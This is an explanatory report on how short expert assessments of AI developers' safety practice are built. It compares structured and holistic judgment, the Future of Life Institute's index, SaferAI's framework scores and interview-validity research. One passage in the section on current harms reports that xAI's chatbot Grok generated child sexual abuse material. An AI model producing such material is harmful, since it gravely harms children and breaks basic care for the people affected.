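# Structured and holistic judgment in short assessments of AI developers' safety practice

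## What a short safety assessment is and what is meant by structure

A short safety assessment is an expert's judgment, made in days or a few weeks, of how well an AI developer manages the risks of its models. An AI developer here means a company that trains advanced general-purpose AI models. The expert works from company documents, sometimes a survey that the company has filled in, and perhaps a few staff interviews. The expert must then judge how mature the developer's safety practice is, often by giving a grade that outsiders will compare with other developers' grades.

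An assessor can get from the documents to a verdict in two broad ways. In structured judgment, the assessor chooses the questions, the rating scales and the rule for combining the ratings before reading any of the documents. In holistic judgment, the assessor decides while reading what deserves attention and how much each thing counts, and forms one overall view. Most real assessments fall somewhere between the two.

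In late September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, each company has until 31 December 2026 to set up an internal team and engage an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the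 auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments prescribes how an auditor should reach a verdict. If a board committee wants an auditor's view at its January meeting, an auditor hired on 31 December will have a month to form one.

Short safety assessments are useful to others besides boards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names users, policymakers, investors and insurers as people who need some way to check that promised safeguards exist. Some insurers exclude all AI-related harms from coverage because the risks are new and poorly characterised. Government agencies and firms that buy AI systems have a similar problem on a smaller scale, since few of them can examine a developer themselves.

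Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much confidence each can support. At the lowest level, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one AI system. They test several versions of it, read a limited set of non-public documents and interview key staff about who reports to whom. They can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between a company's stated policy and its paperwork. Because they take the company's statements largely at face value, they cannot detect undisclosed models, deliberate concealment, or gaps between the paperwork and what staff actually do. The next level takes months at least. A judgment about a whole developer made in a few weeks is therefore broader than Brundage and colleagues think such limited access can support.

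### Safety frameworks and safety maturity

A short assessment naturally starts with the developer's safety framework, its published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes four components that these frameworks usually have. In risk identification, the company explains how its models could lead to catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each threat. Risk assessment covers the tests that show whether a model is near a threshold. Risk mitigation lists the safeguards that apply once a model reaches one, up to a halt in development. Risk governance covers how the company makes sure it follows the policy.

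OpenAI's framework ties required safeguards to a model's capabilities. METR, the evaluation group that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, quotes the framework's second version in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. A "Critical" model would open a new kind of route, and OpenAI requires safeguards while it is still in development.

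METR counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for deployed models, nine defined capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development. Frameworks that use the same terms may still make different commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they differ in how they define risk tiers, how often the company must test, and whether the last resort is to pause development or to delete the model. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

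A framework is still a statement of intent. Safety maturity is how far a developer's risk management is defined, carried out, checked and improved. The term comes from the maturity model, a tool managers have used since the 1980s that lays out stages of progress in an organisational skill. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) presents a maturity model for AI based on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It uses four tiers that NIST applies to privacy and cybersecurity. Activities in the lowest tier, "partial", are ad hoc and reactive. "Risk informed" activities happen, but irregularly. "Repeatable" activities follow organisation-wide policies or systematic practice, and "adaptive" activities also change as the product and its surroundings change.

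An assessor who reads only policies will often overrate maturity. Dotan and colleagues cite a review of large companies in 2022 in which 76% had made AI ethics commitments, employed AI ethics staff or spoken publicly on the subject, while 9% reported documenting their data and models and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents. Such an assessor can also underrate maturity. One startup worried that its lack of written company-wide policies would hide its working processes.

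Maturity also differs from the safety of any one model. A developer with careful routines can still release a model that does harm, and a careless one can avoid harm for a while by luck. Dotan and colleagues deliberately leave outcomes out of their scoring, and they acknowledge that a company may look mature on their maturity model and still have a poor record on actual harm.

### The three parts of structure

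It is more useful to treat structure as a matter of degree than to divide assessments into structured and unstructured, as people tend to do. The degree depends on how far the assessor has fixed each of three things in advance: the questions, the rating scales and the method of combining the ratings.

An assessor with fixed questions looks for the same things at every developer. Alaga and colleagues propose seven criteria for a safety framework, such as credibility, feasibility and transparency, and 21 indicators to make the criteria concrete. One indicator under the compliance criterion is whether it is clear who is responsible for implementing the framework. An assessor without fixed questions might spend the whole visit on that point at one company and never raise it at the next.

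Fixed scales constrain how assessors score answers. A scale from 1 to 5 without descriptions constrains them very little, because each assessor decides what a 3 means. Alaga and colleagues describe each grade from A to F, but they use the same general terms for every criterion: a B framework "mostly satisfies" the criterion and a D framework "partially satisfies" it. They concede that graders may struggle to tell the middle grades apart. An anchored rating scale attaches a written example to each point. The maturity survey in *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) has one for risk management. Its five levels, from lowest to highest, are no framework; a general framework not written for AI; an analysis of the gaps in that framework; a defined AI framework that the company is at least rolling out; and a framework in full operation with dedicated staff or money to keep it current. An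 assessor can compare a company's documents with these descriptions and choose the one that fits.

Fixed combination, or mechanical combination, means that a formula turns the separate ratings into one score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives four dimensions equal weight, which is itself a judgment about what matters. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) fixes 37 indicators but lets its expert reviewers decide how much each one counts. Alaga and colleagues supply no weights and advise against a single overall grade, because they would not praise a framework that earned Fs for credibility and robustness and As for everything else. If F is worth 0 and A is worth 5, the plain average of those seven grades is about 3.6, between a C and a B.

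The maturity model of Dotan and colleagues keeps the parts visibly separate. Its questions are 60 statements in nine topics, such as "We regularly evaluate and document security issues related to our AI systems". For each statement the evaluator rates three qualities as low, medium or high: how completely the activity covers NIST's recommendations, how robust it is (regular, systematic, properly staffed and so on), and how wide a range of people contribute to it. A rule then converts the three ratings into a score. Low counts as one point, medium as two and high as three. A statement scores 1 for a total of 3 points, 2 for 4 or 5, 3 for 6 or 7, 4 for 8, and 5 for 9. The score for a whole area is the average across its statements.

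An activity that is high on coverage and robustness but involves hardly anyone outside the team gets 7 points and a score of 3, the same score as an activity that is middling on all counts. The arithmetic is fixed, but the judgments that go into it leave much to the evaluator's discretion, and evaluators may also choose to score the nine topics instead of the 60 statements. Dotan and colleagues therefore expect large differences between evaluators, and regard some subjectivity as a feature of the exercise.

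Each part can be used without the others. An assessor may ask every developer the same questions and then form an overall impression without fixed rules, or read the documents without set questions and then fill in a weighted form. Evidence for one part is therefore not evidence for the rest. For example, a study showing that fixed questions help would not establish whether a formula helps.

### The same file judged both ways

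In an invented example, an assessor has two days to assess a developer and has prepared four questions, each with an anchored scale from 1 to 5. For the question on testing, a 1 means that the developer runs no tests for dangerous capabilities, a 3 means that it finishes them before most releases, and a 5 means that it finishes them before every release and a named person signs off on the results.

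| Fixed question | What the file shows | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Has the developer defined which capabilities call for stronger safeguards? | The framework sets thresholds for three of the four risks it names | 4 |
| Does it test for them before release? | The framework promises this, but two of the last three test reports are dated after the release | 2 |
| Can a named person stop a release? | A written procedure gives the head of safety this power; nobody remembers her using it | 3 |
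| Do outsiders check that the developer follows its framework? | No | 1 |

The ratings add up to 10, and with equal weights the developer scores 2.5 out of 5.

A holistic assessor with the same file might focus on the dates on the test reports. She might reason that thresholds do nothing if the tests come after the launch, give the well-written framework little weight, and score the developer 1 if asked for a number. A colleague who has just had a good hour-long meeting with the head of safety might attribute the dates to slow paperwork and give a 4.

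Either of them could be right. The average gives late testing a quarter of the weight, and it may deserve most of it. The structured assessor could have written a rule beforehand, such as that no developer scores above 2 if it tests after release, but only if she had thought of the case. But the form made her ask about outside checks, which neither holistic reader brought up. A middle course is to keep the four questions and ratings, drop the average, and let the assessor give an overall verdict with the ratings in view.

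### Reliability, validity and the criterion

Choosing between these methods on evidence requires knowing what a good assessment would look like in the data. Research on hiring has standard terms for this. Suppose two interviewers separately rate five applicants for a sales job from 1 to 5. The employer hires all five, and a year later a supervisor who has not seen the ratings scores their work on the same scale.

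| Applicant | Interviewer 1 | Interviewer 2 | Job performance after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The criterion is the later outcome against which researchers check the assessment, here the supervisor's score. Validity, as this reference uses the word, is the correlation between the assessment's scores and the criterion. The correlation of two sets of scores x and y, with means x̄ and ȳ, is

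r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The correlation is 1 when the scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Every column in the table has a mean of 3. Interviewer 1's ratings differ from that mean by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the performance scores differ from it by −1, −2, 1, 0 and 2. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the products gives 8. The squared differences add up to 10 in each column, so the correlation is 8/10, or 0.8. The same calculation for Interviewer 2 gives 0.5, so Interviewer 1 was the better predictor of this outcome.

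Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which independent assessors order or score the same cases alike, on a scale from 0 to 1. One simple measure is the correlation between the two interviewers' ratings, which is 0.6 here. Correlation reflects only relative standing, so if Interviewer 2 had rated every applicant exactly one point lower than Interviewer 1 did, it would be 1 even though the two disagreed about every score. Such a disagreement doesn't affect a ranking, but it can change who meets a pass mark.

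Agreement alone does not make an assessment valid. Two interviewers hiring salespeople may agree closely because both are swayed by confident talkers, but if confidence is unrelated to selling, their ratings won't predict sales. Two assessors who both admire a polished safety framework could fail in the same way. Validity also depends on the criterion. An interview may predict a supervisor's opinion better than actual sales, so a validity figure means little unless the reader knows what the researchers were trying to predict.

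The largest body of research on structured and holistic judgment comes from hiring, mainly because employers interview many people for the same job, some with a fixed form and some without, and can later see how supervisors rate the people they hired. Psychologists have been comparing such records for about a century. AI developers are much harder to study this way because there are few of them and there is no agreed equivalent of a supervisor's rating. Even if all twelve companies on METR's list had been assessed and their outcomes were known, there would be only twelve cases to compare.

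## How AI developers are graded today

Two nonprofits regularly publish scores for AI developers' safety practice. The Future of Life Institute relies on a panel of experts, while SaferAI, a French organisation, scores companies' safety frameworks line by line. A third project, Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, last updated its scores in September 2025.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff first chose nine companies, using a public ranking of models from 11 April, looking for continued investment in advanced systems, and making sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one company. They kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use of their models.

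The 37 indicators fall into six domains: information sharing (ten), current harms (nine), risk assessment (six), and safety frameworks, existential safety and governance (four each). Existential safety here means a company's plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The staff picked indicators for which they could find evidence that distinguishes one company from another. They left out spending on security for model weights, the files that make up a trained model, because companies rarely disclose it.

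On 20 April the institute emailed the companies a 35-question survey about matters they rarely publish, such as whistleblowing policies, the terms on which outsiders test their models, and their internal use of those models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Replying is itself one of the 37 indicators, so a company that doesn't reply can lose marks on that indicator and on any others where the missing answers leave reviewers with less to credit.

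The staff then sorted the survey replies and public evidence into grading sheets, which fill about 85 pages of the published report. For each indicator, the sheets give a definition, a reason for including it and an entry for every company. Under biological and chemical risk, the entry for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lists nine kinds of test and describes how OpenAI ran them, while the entry for Mistral's model reads "Not Mentioned". The sheets also summarise relevant American, European and Chinese rules, which the institute states are background and not a marking scheme. Since reviewers work from the sheets, the staff who write them influence the grades.

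Seven reviewers received the sheets on 3 June. They include computer scientists such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and governance specialists such as Robert Trager of Oxford. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving each company a single letter per domain. The sheets describe each grade from A to F, and reviewers may add a plus or a minus. For risk assessment, an A means comprehensive, state-of-the-art testing with strong independent review, a C means partial assessments with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment.

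Reviewers have no rule for turning four, six or ten indicators into one letter grade. The rest of the method is mechanical. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
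|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
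| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Overall letter grades can make small changes look large. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C when its score fell from 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition to 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. (One passage of the July report still gives OpenAI a C+.) Google DeepMind's score fell more, from 2.08 to 2.01, but it kept its C. Anthropic's score barely changed, from 2.67 to 2.66, leaving it just short of a B-.

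In the current harms domain, reviewers used their discretion to give Google DeepMind a C and xAI an F, although xAI did no worse on two sets of tests. Both companies scored 0.57 on TrustLLM, a benchmark covering matters such as truthfulness, fairness and privacy. On tests from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, xAI averaged 47.1 and Google DeepMind 57.7, where lower is better. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot Grok had generated child sexual abuse material on a mass scale. Under a formula that weighted all nine indicators equally, the record of incidents would have counted for one ninth of the grade.

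Reviewers can also weigh a company's conduct against its written policies. Meta's whistleblowing policy did reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and had suppressed dissent in other cases.

The same freedom lets reviewers treat companies unevenly. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, and xAI and Mistral were actively seeking defence partnerships. The reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in their comments on Anthropic. They also had no common rule for missing evidence. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation.

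Outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers differed, because the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. They can read the evidence, though much of it comes from the companies. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and that a focus on documents may undervalue safety culture.

AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported the results on 8 July. The reviewers therefore had at most five weeks with the evidence, and the whole process took about eleven weeks from survey to publication. The hours each reviewer spent would be a more useful figure for a short assessment, but they are not public.

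The index has fixed questions and a partly fixed scale. For the third part of structure, combination, it uses holistic judgment to reach a grade in each domain and a fixed rule to combine the domain grades.

### SaferAI's line-by-line scores

Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI fixed much more in advance. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one and had done so. Six other signatories, including Mistral, had not published a framework and received no score, so the lowest score in the ranking does not mark the worst performance in the industry. The index, by contrast, gave Mistral an F for safety frameworks.

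For its first ratings, in 2024, SaferAI read all of a company's public documents, including research papers and model cards (the reports developers publish about individual models). *Towards quantitative AI risk management* describes that earlier system, which graded companies out of 5 and found none close to the "strong" range above 4. SaferAI later narrowed the evidence to the frameworks alone. A framework is a standing commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something the company tried once. Large companies also publish more, which could have favoured them. The narrower scope makes comparison fairer, but assessors no longer give credit for good practice that a company describes elsewhere.

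The form has 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. SaferAI derived them from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion is whether the framework states a risk tolerance, meaning the maximum risk the company will accept, for every kind of risk it covers. A company could express this as a number of deaths for biological weapons, as economic damage for cyberattacks, or as a description of a scenario.

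An assessor gives each criterion one of seven scores:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged |
| 25% | Partially addressed, with few details |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Excellently addressed, in comprehensive detail |
| 100% | Fulfilled to the highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller near the ends of the scale because SaferAI thinks that distinguishing absence from a bare mention takes more precision than distinguishing between frameworks in the middle. Firm language scores higher than discretionary language, so a company that says it "will" pause development scores higher than one that says it "may consider" doing so. On a few criteria, companies can reach the same score in different ways. For example, a company with weak internal evaluation can still get full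 marks if it commissions robust external evaluation.

One researcher initially scored three of the dimensions, and a second scored governance. Two more then checked every score for sound reasoning and consistency between companies, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This probably removed careless errors, but the team reached the final scores together, so they don't show how closely separate scorers would have agreed.

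The team scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, giving 780 scores in total. For each score they published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, in more than 100,000 words overall, or roughly 130 per score. A company that thinks it deserved 50% rather than 25% on a criterion can see which passage led to the score and dispute it. The index is less specific because its reviewers give one letter grade for a whole domain.

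*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* doesn't report how long the scoring took. If each score took ten minutes, one person would need 130 hours, or a little over three working weeks, for all 780 scores, and about eleven hours for a single company. At that pace, an assessor could complete even a form this long for one company in two days, though probably without the written reasons that make the scores easy to check.

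### How the weights add up

SaferAI's formula is a set of nested weighted averages. For example, in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a score sheet built on SaferAI's criteria, risk identification makes up 25% of the overall score. The classification of known risks makes up 40% of the risk identification score. Half of the classification score depends on how well the framework covers the risks described in research, and the other half on whether the company justifies leaving any out.

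Anthropic scored 50% for coverage and 10% for justification, so its score for classification was

0.50 × 50% + 0.50 × 10% = 30%

This contributed 0.25 × 0.40 × 30, or 3 percentage points, to its overall score.

The criteria differ considerably in weight. Coverage of known risks accounts for 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 5%, of the total. The expertise of outside red-teamers, people who probe a model for dangers nobody has yet identified, accounts for 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.33, or about 0.5%. Someone at SaferAI had to decide that the first should count ten times as much as the second. SaferAI makes these judgments once and publishes them, whereas an index reviewer makes similar ones privately and perhaps differently for each company.

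A high score on one item does not raise a developer's total very much. In the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), a companion sheet, xAI scored 75% for naming a person responsible for each risk, while Anthropic scored 25%. But xAI scored 0% for having an executive risk officer, while Anthropic scored 75%, and xAI's governance total was 23%, compared with Anthropic's 48%.

### What SaferAI found

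In the later assessment of all twelve frameworks, Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, was third with 24%, followed by Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8%. Anthropic's 34% is the unweighted average of its scores for risk identification (26%), risk analysis (21%), risk treatment (41%) and governance (49%).

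*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* measures companies against an ideal taken from much older industries, which it calls aspirational, so these low percentages are not comparable to ordinary school marks. To show what is already feasible, the paper also combines the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion, using the usual weights. A company that adopted all of these best practices would score 54%.

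The form gave clear results on points a reader might otherwise overlook. No company scored above 10% on processes for discovering unknown kinds of risk, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero.

The researchers acknowledge gaps in what such scores measure. A framework can score well for setting capability thresholds even if they are too high to be useful. A company can also ignore its own framework. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Readers can check the published reasons for every score for favouritism, but the conflict of interest remains.

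SaferAI has repeated the exercise several times. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on a July 2025 round that also used 65 criteria and a scale from 0% to 100%. Reusing one form lets readers follow a company over time, provided they check which framework each round covered. Anthropic's score of 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced with version 3 in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

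For its safety frameworks domain, the index uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied, but its own panel scores developers by expert judgment, whereas SaferAI uses a formula. SaferAI's formula put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The panel was assessing newer frameworks, so the difference in method may not explain the different rankings.

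### Earlier formats

Researchers had tried a much faster version in 2023. On 27 October, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government published 42 recommended practices for AI developers. At its request, six companies published their safety policies the same day. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and 13 colleagues compared the policies with the government's list, and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published their rapid review on 31 October.

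The scorers gave a company 2 points for each practice its policy met, 1 for each it "maybe" met and 0 for each it did not meet. At least two people independently assigned and checked each score. The maximum for all 42 practices was 84 points, and the group converted the percentages into letter grades, with an A for 90% or more and an F for less than 50%. Anthropic came first with 82%, a B. Google DeepMind and Microsoft had 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

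All three parts of structure were fixed here, and the form was simple enough to complete in days, but this made the results coarse. One point is worth about 1.2 percentage points, so changing a single "maybe" to "meets" would have brought OpenAI level with Google DeepMind. Every practice also counted equally, including the one about conducting research to advance AI safety. All six companies met that one, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the government had worded it too vaguely.

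They also found that Anthropic had lost most of its points on the practices for controlling and auditing data. It seemed to have read the government's request as covering only users' data, so it wrote nothing about its training data in general. On the form, this counted as a failure to meet the practices. An assessor who had the same documents and could call Anthropic for ten minutes might have learned whether it lacked the practices or had misread the request.

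The group put its spreadsheet online so that readers could change any score and see the effect on the totals. This was an easy way to make a hurried judgment open to correction, and it worked only because the scorers had used a fixed rule to combine the scores.

In 2024, Alaga and colleagues published a rubric with seven criteria and 21 indicators, but no grades for any real company. They proposed three ways to apply it. The one that takes the fewest resources is a survey, in which independent experts, ideally more than 20, grade each criterion from A to F and the organisers report the averages and the spread. The experts would use the indicators only as prompts, because grading all 21 would often take too long.

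The second option is a Delphi study, a method of collecting expert opinion in rounds. The experts fill in the same survey, read an anonymous summary of everyone's grades and reasons, discuss them in a workshop and may then change their own grades. This exposes each expert to arguments they had not considered. A Delphi study takes longer to organise, and Alaga and colleagues warn that participants may drift towards the views of the most prominent experts rather than the best arguments.

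The third option, an audit, applies the same rubric to better evidence. Auditors would see confidential material, interview key staff and perhaps watch safety tests at the company's offices. They could judge much better whether the people who carry out a framework have the time, money and authority to do so. But an audit costs more and depends on the company's cooperation. All the options use the same questions and scale and differ only in who applies them and what evidence they can see, so an assessor could start with a survey and move to an audit later without rewriting the form.

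The AI Safety Index resembles the survey option, but has seven reviewers instead of 20. SaferAI's procedure doesn't match any of the three options. A single in-house team does the scoring and settles disagreements among its members.

### Assessors inside the company

Some outsiders already see more than documents because developers let them test models before release, on terms described in the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets. At both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the longest continuous access any outside tester had before a release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI gave testers versions of its model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and let those who needed it read the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind switched off the safety filters relevant to each tester's subject. Both companies allowed testers more queries than ordinary customers get, but still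 set limits.

The developers kept considerable control over what the public learned. Testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from the period before release, and OpenAI had the final say on what went into its report on the model. It offered to pay all its testers, although some declined, and said that no payment depended on the results. Many of OpenAI's own staff had already been using the model before the outside tests ended. However good their access, testers examining a model could find out whether GPT-5.5 would help someone with a cyberattack, but not whether OpenAI reliably acts on such findings.

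Two arrangements from the autumn of 2026 go further. In one, announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to bank examiners who work permanently inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto a report.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

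An embedded assessor can observe behaviour that a reader of documents can't. If a framework promises that tests will finish before release, the assessor can see what managers do when a test runs late. But embedded assessments are hard to compare across developers. Six people who know Anthropic well don't know Google DeepMind or Mistral equally well, and an organisation with an agreed scope at OpenAI may never look at the parts of the company outside it. Unless these assessors ask every developer the same questions, readers of their reports will learn a lot about individual companies but little about which is ahead. Short assessments cover more developers in less depth, and the four formats below balance breadth and depth differently.

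| | Future of Life Institute, 2026 | *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025 | Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2023 | Alaga and colleagues, 2024 (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Public documents, benchmarks, news reports and a company survey | Published safety frameworks only | Policies that companies published for the 2023 summit | Safety frameworks; audits add confidential documents and interviews |
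| Questions | 37 indicators in six domains | 65 criteria in four dimensions | 42 government-recommended practices | Seven criteria with 21 indicators |
| Scale | A to F with plus and minus, worded for each domain | Seven worded points from 0% to 100%, with checklists | 0, 1 or 2 | A to F, with the same wording for every criterion |
| Combination | Reviewers' judgment within domains, then plain averages | Fixed weights throughout | Sum of points, converted to a percentage and a letter | No overall grade recommended |
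| Assessors | Seven outside experts, each grading some of the domains | Two initial scorers, one per criterion, and two reviewers | 15 researchers, at least two per score | Ideally more than 20 experts for a survey; a panel or an audit firm otherwise |
| Time taken | About eleven weeks from survey to publication, at most five of them for grading | Not published | Four days | Shortest for a survey, longest for an audit |

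## Whether structured interviews predict better than unstructured ones

Psychologists have pooled hundreds of correlations between job interview ratings and later performance. On average, structured interviews have predicted performance better than unstructured ones. The size of the advantage depends on how researchers adjust the raw correlations, and one well-known reanalysis found no advantage.

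Three reviews published between 1971 and 1984 put the average correlation between interview ratings and later performance at 0.14 to 0.19, and many personnel psychologists concluded that interviews were a poor way to choose staff. Those reviews combined all kinds of interview. When Wiesner and Cronshaw separated them in 1988, they estimated a validity of 0.63 for structured interviews and 0.20 for unstructured ones.

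### The 1994 comparison

Much of the later argument concerns a single collection of studies, which McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994) assembled for *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies). They spent eight years searching and found 245 correlations covering 86,311 people. They generally classed an interview as structured if the employer had set the questions and acceptable answers in advance and interviewers rated the answers accordingly. In unstructured interviews, applicants typically got different questions and interviewers seldom had a scoring guide.

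| Outcome | Type of interview | Correlations | People | Average observed correlation | Corrected validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | Structured | 106 | 12,847 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Job performance | Unstructured | 39 | 9,330 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Performance in training | Structured | 26 | 3,576 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Performance in training | Unstructured | 30 | 47,576 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

The difference for job performance is real but modest. Suppose an employer picks the higher-rated of two random applicants. If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, the employer gets the better worker about 65% of the time when validity is 0.44 and about 61% of the time when it is 0.33. A coin toss would give 50%.

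Structured interviews predicted performance in training no better than unstructured ones. This result is less solid than one would expect from the number of people, because one 1947 study supplied 37,862 of the 47,576 people in the unstructured group.

Structured interviews didn't lead on every measure of job performance either. McDaniel and colleagues separated performance ratings that supervisors gave purely for research from those that companies collected for their own purposes, such as annual appraisals. Among interviews about job-related matters, structured ones predicted the research ratings better (0.51 to 0.38), but unstructured ones predicted the companies' own ratings slightly better (0.41 to 0.37). McDaniel and colleagues trust the research ratings more because company ratings tend to be lenient and open to outside influences, but they had only nine correlations between unstructured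 interviews and research ratings.

They also recorded whether interviewers had seen applicants' scores on tests of mental ability. Unstructured interviews did better both when interviewers had seen the scores (0.34 to 0.16) and when they had not (0.57 to 0.40). The overall lead for structured interviews came entirely from studies that did not report whether interviewers had seen the scores, where structured interviews were ahead by 0.50 to 0.26. The two results in favour of unstructured interviews rest on only five and nine correlations, so they may well be due to chance. Still, the overall advantage of 0.44 to 0.33 for structured interviews may not hold in every setting.

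The data probably overstate how well ordinary unstructured interviews predict. Researchers can calculate a correlation only if the interviewer gives a rating, and many ordinary interviewers never do. McDaniel and colleagues therefore expect casual, conversational interviews to predict less well than the unstructured interviews in their sample.

### Two corrections and a worked example

The corrected figures in the table are nearly twice the observed ones. Researchers correct the observed correlations because supervisors' ratings contain errors and employers never see how rejected applicants would have performed.

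Two supervisors often disagree about the same employee, so even a perfect interview could not perfectly predict either one's rating. Researchers correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the performance measure's reliability. McDaniel and colleagues used an average reliability of 0.60 for job performance. One reviewer of their article thought this was too low, which would make the correction too large. McDaniel and colleagues replied that it was probably too high, since a study of 9,975 employees had found a reliability of 0.48 for a single supervisor's ratings.

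The other problem is range restriction. In the earlier example of five sales applicants, Interviewer 1's ratings correlated at 0.8 with performance. If the employer had hired only C, D and E, the three with the highest ratings, the correlation among them would have been 0.5. The interviewer's judgment would have been just as good, but the calculation would have left out the weaker applicants.

Researchers measure this narrowing with u, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the ratings among people hired divided by that among all applicants. A value of 1 means no narrowing. Most studies don't report u, but McDaniel and colleagues found 14 usable values, with an average of 0.68.

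If r is the observed correlation and r_yy is the reliability of the criterion, the two steps are:

r₁ = r / √r_yy

corrected validity = (r₁ / u) / √[1 + r₁²(1/u² − 1)]

*Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making* (Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt, 2013) reanalyzed the 1994 data, averaging the correlations by a slightly different method, and found an observed correlation of 0.187 for unstructured interviews. Dividing by √0.60 (0.775) gives 0.241. For the second step, 0.241 divided by 0.68 is 0.354. The expression under the square root is 1 + 0.058 × 1.163, or 1.068, and its square root is 1.033. Dividing 0.354 by 1.033 gives a corrected validity of 0.343.

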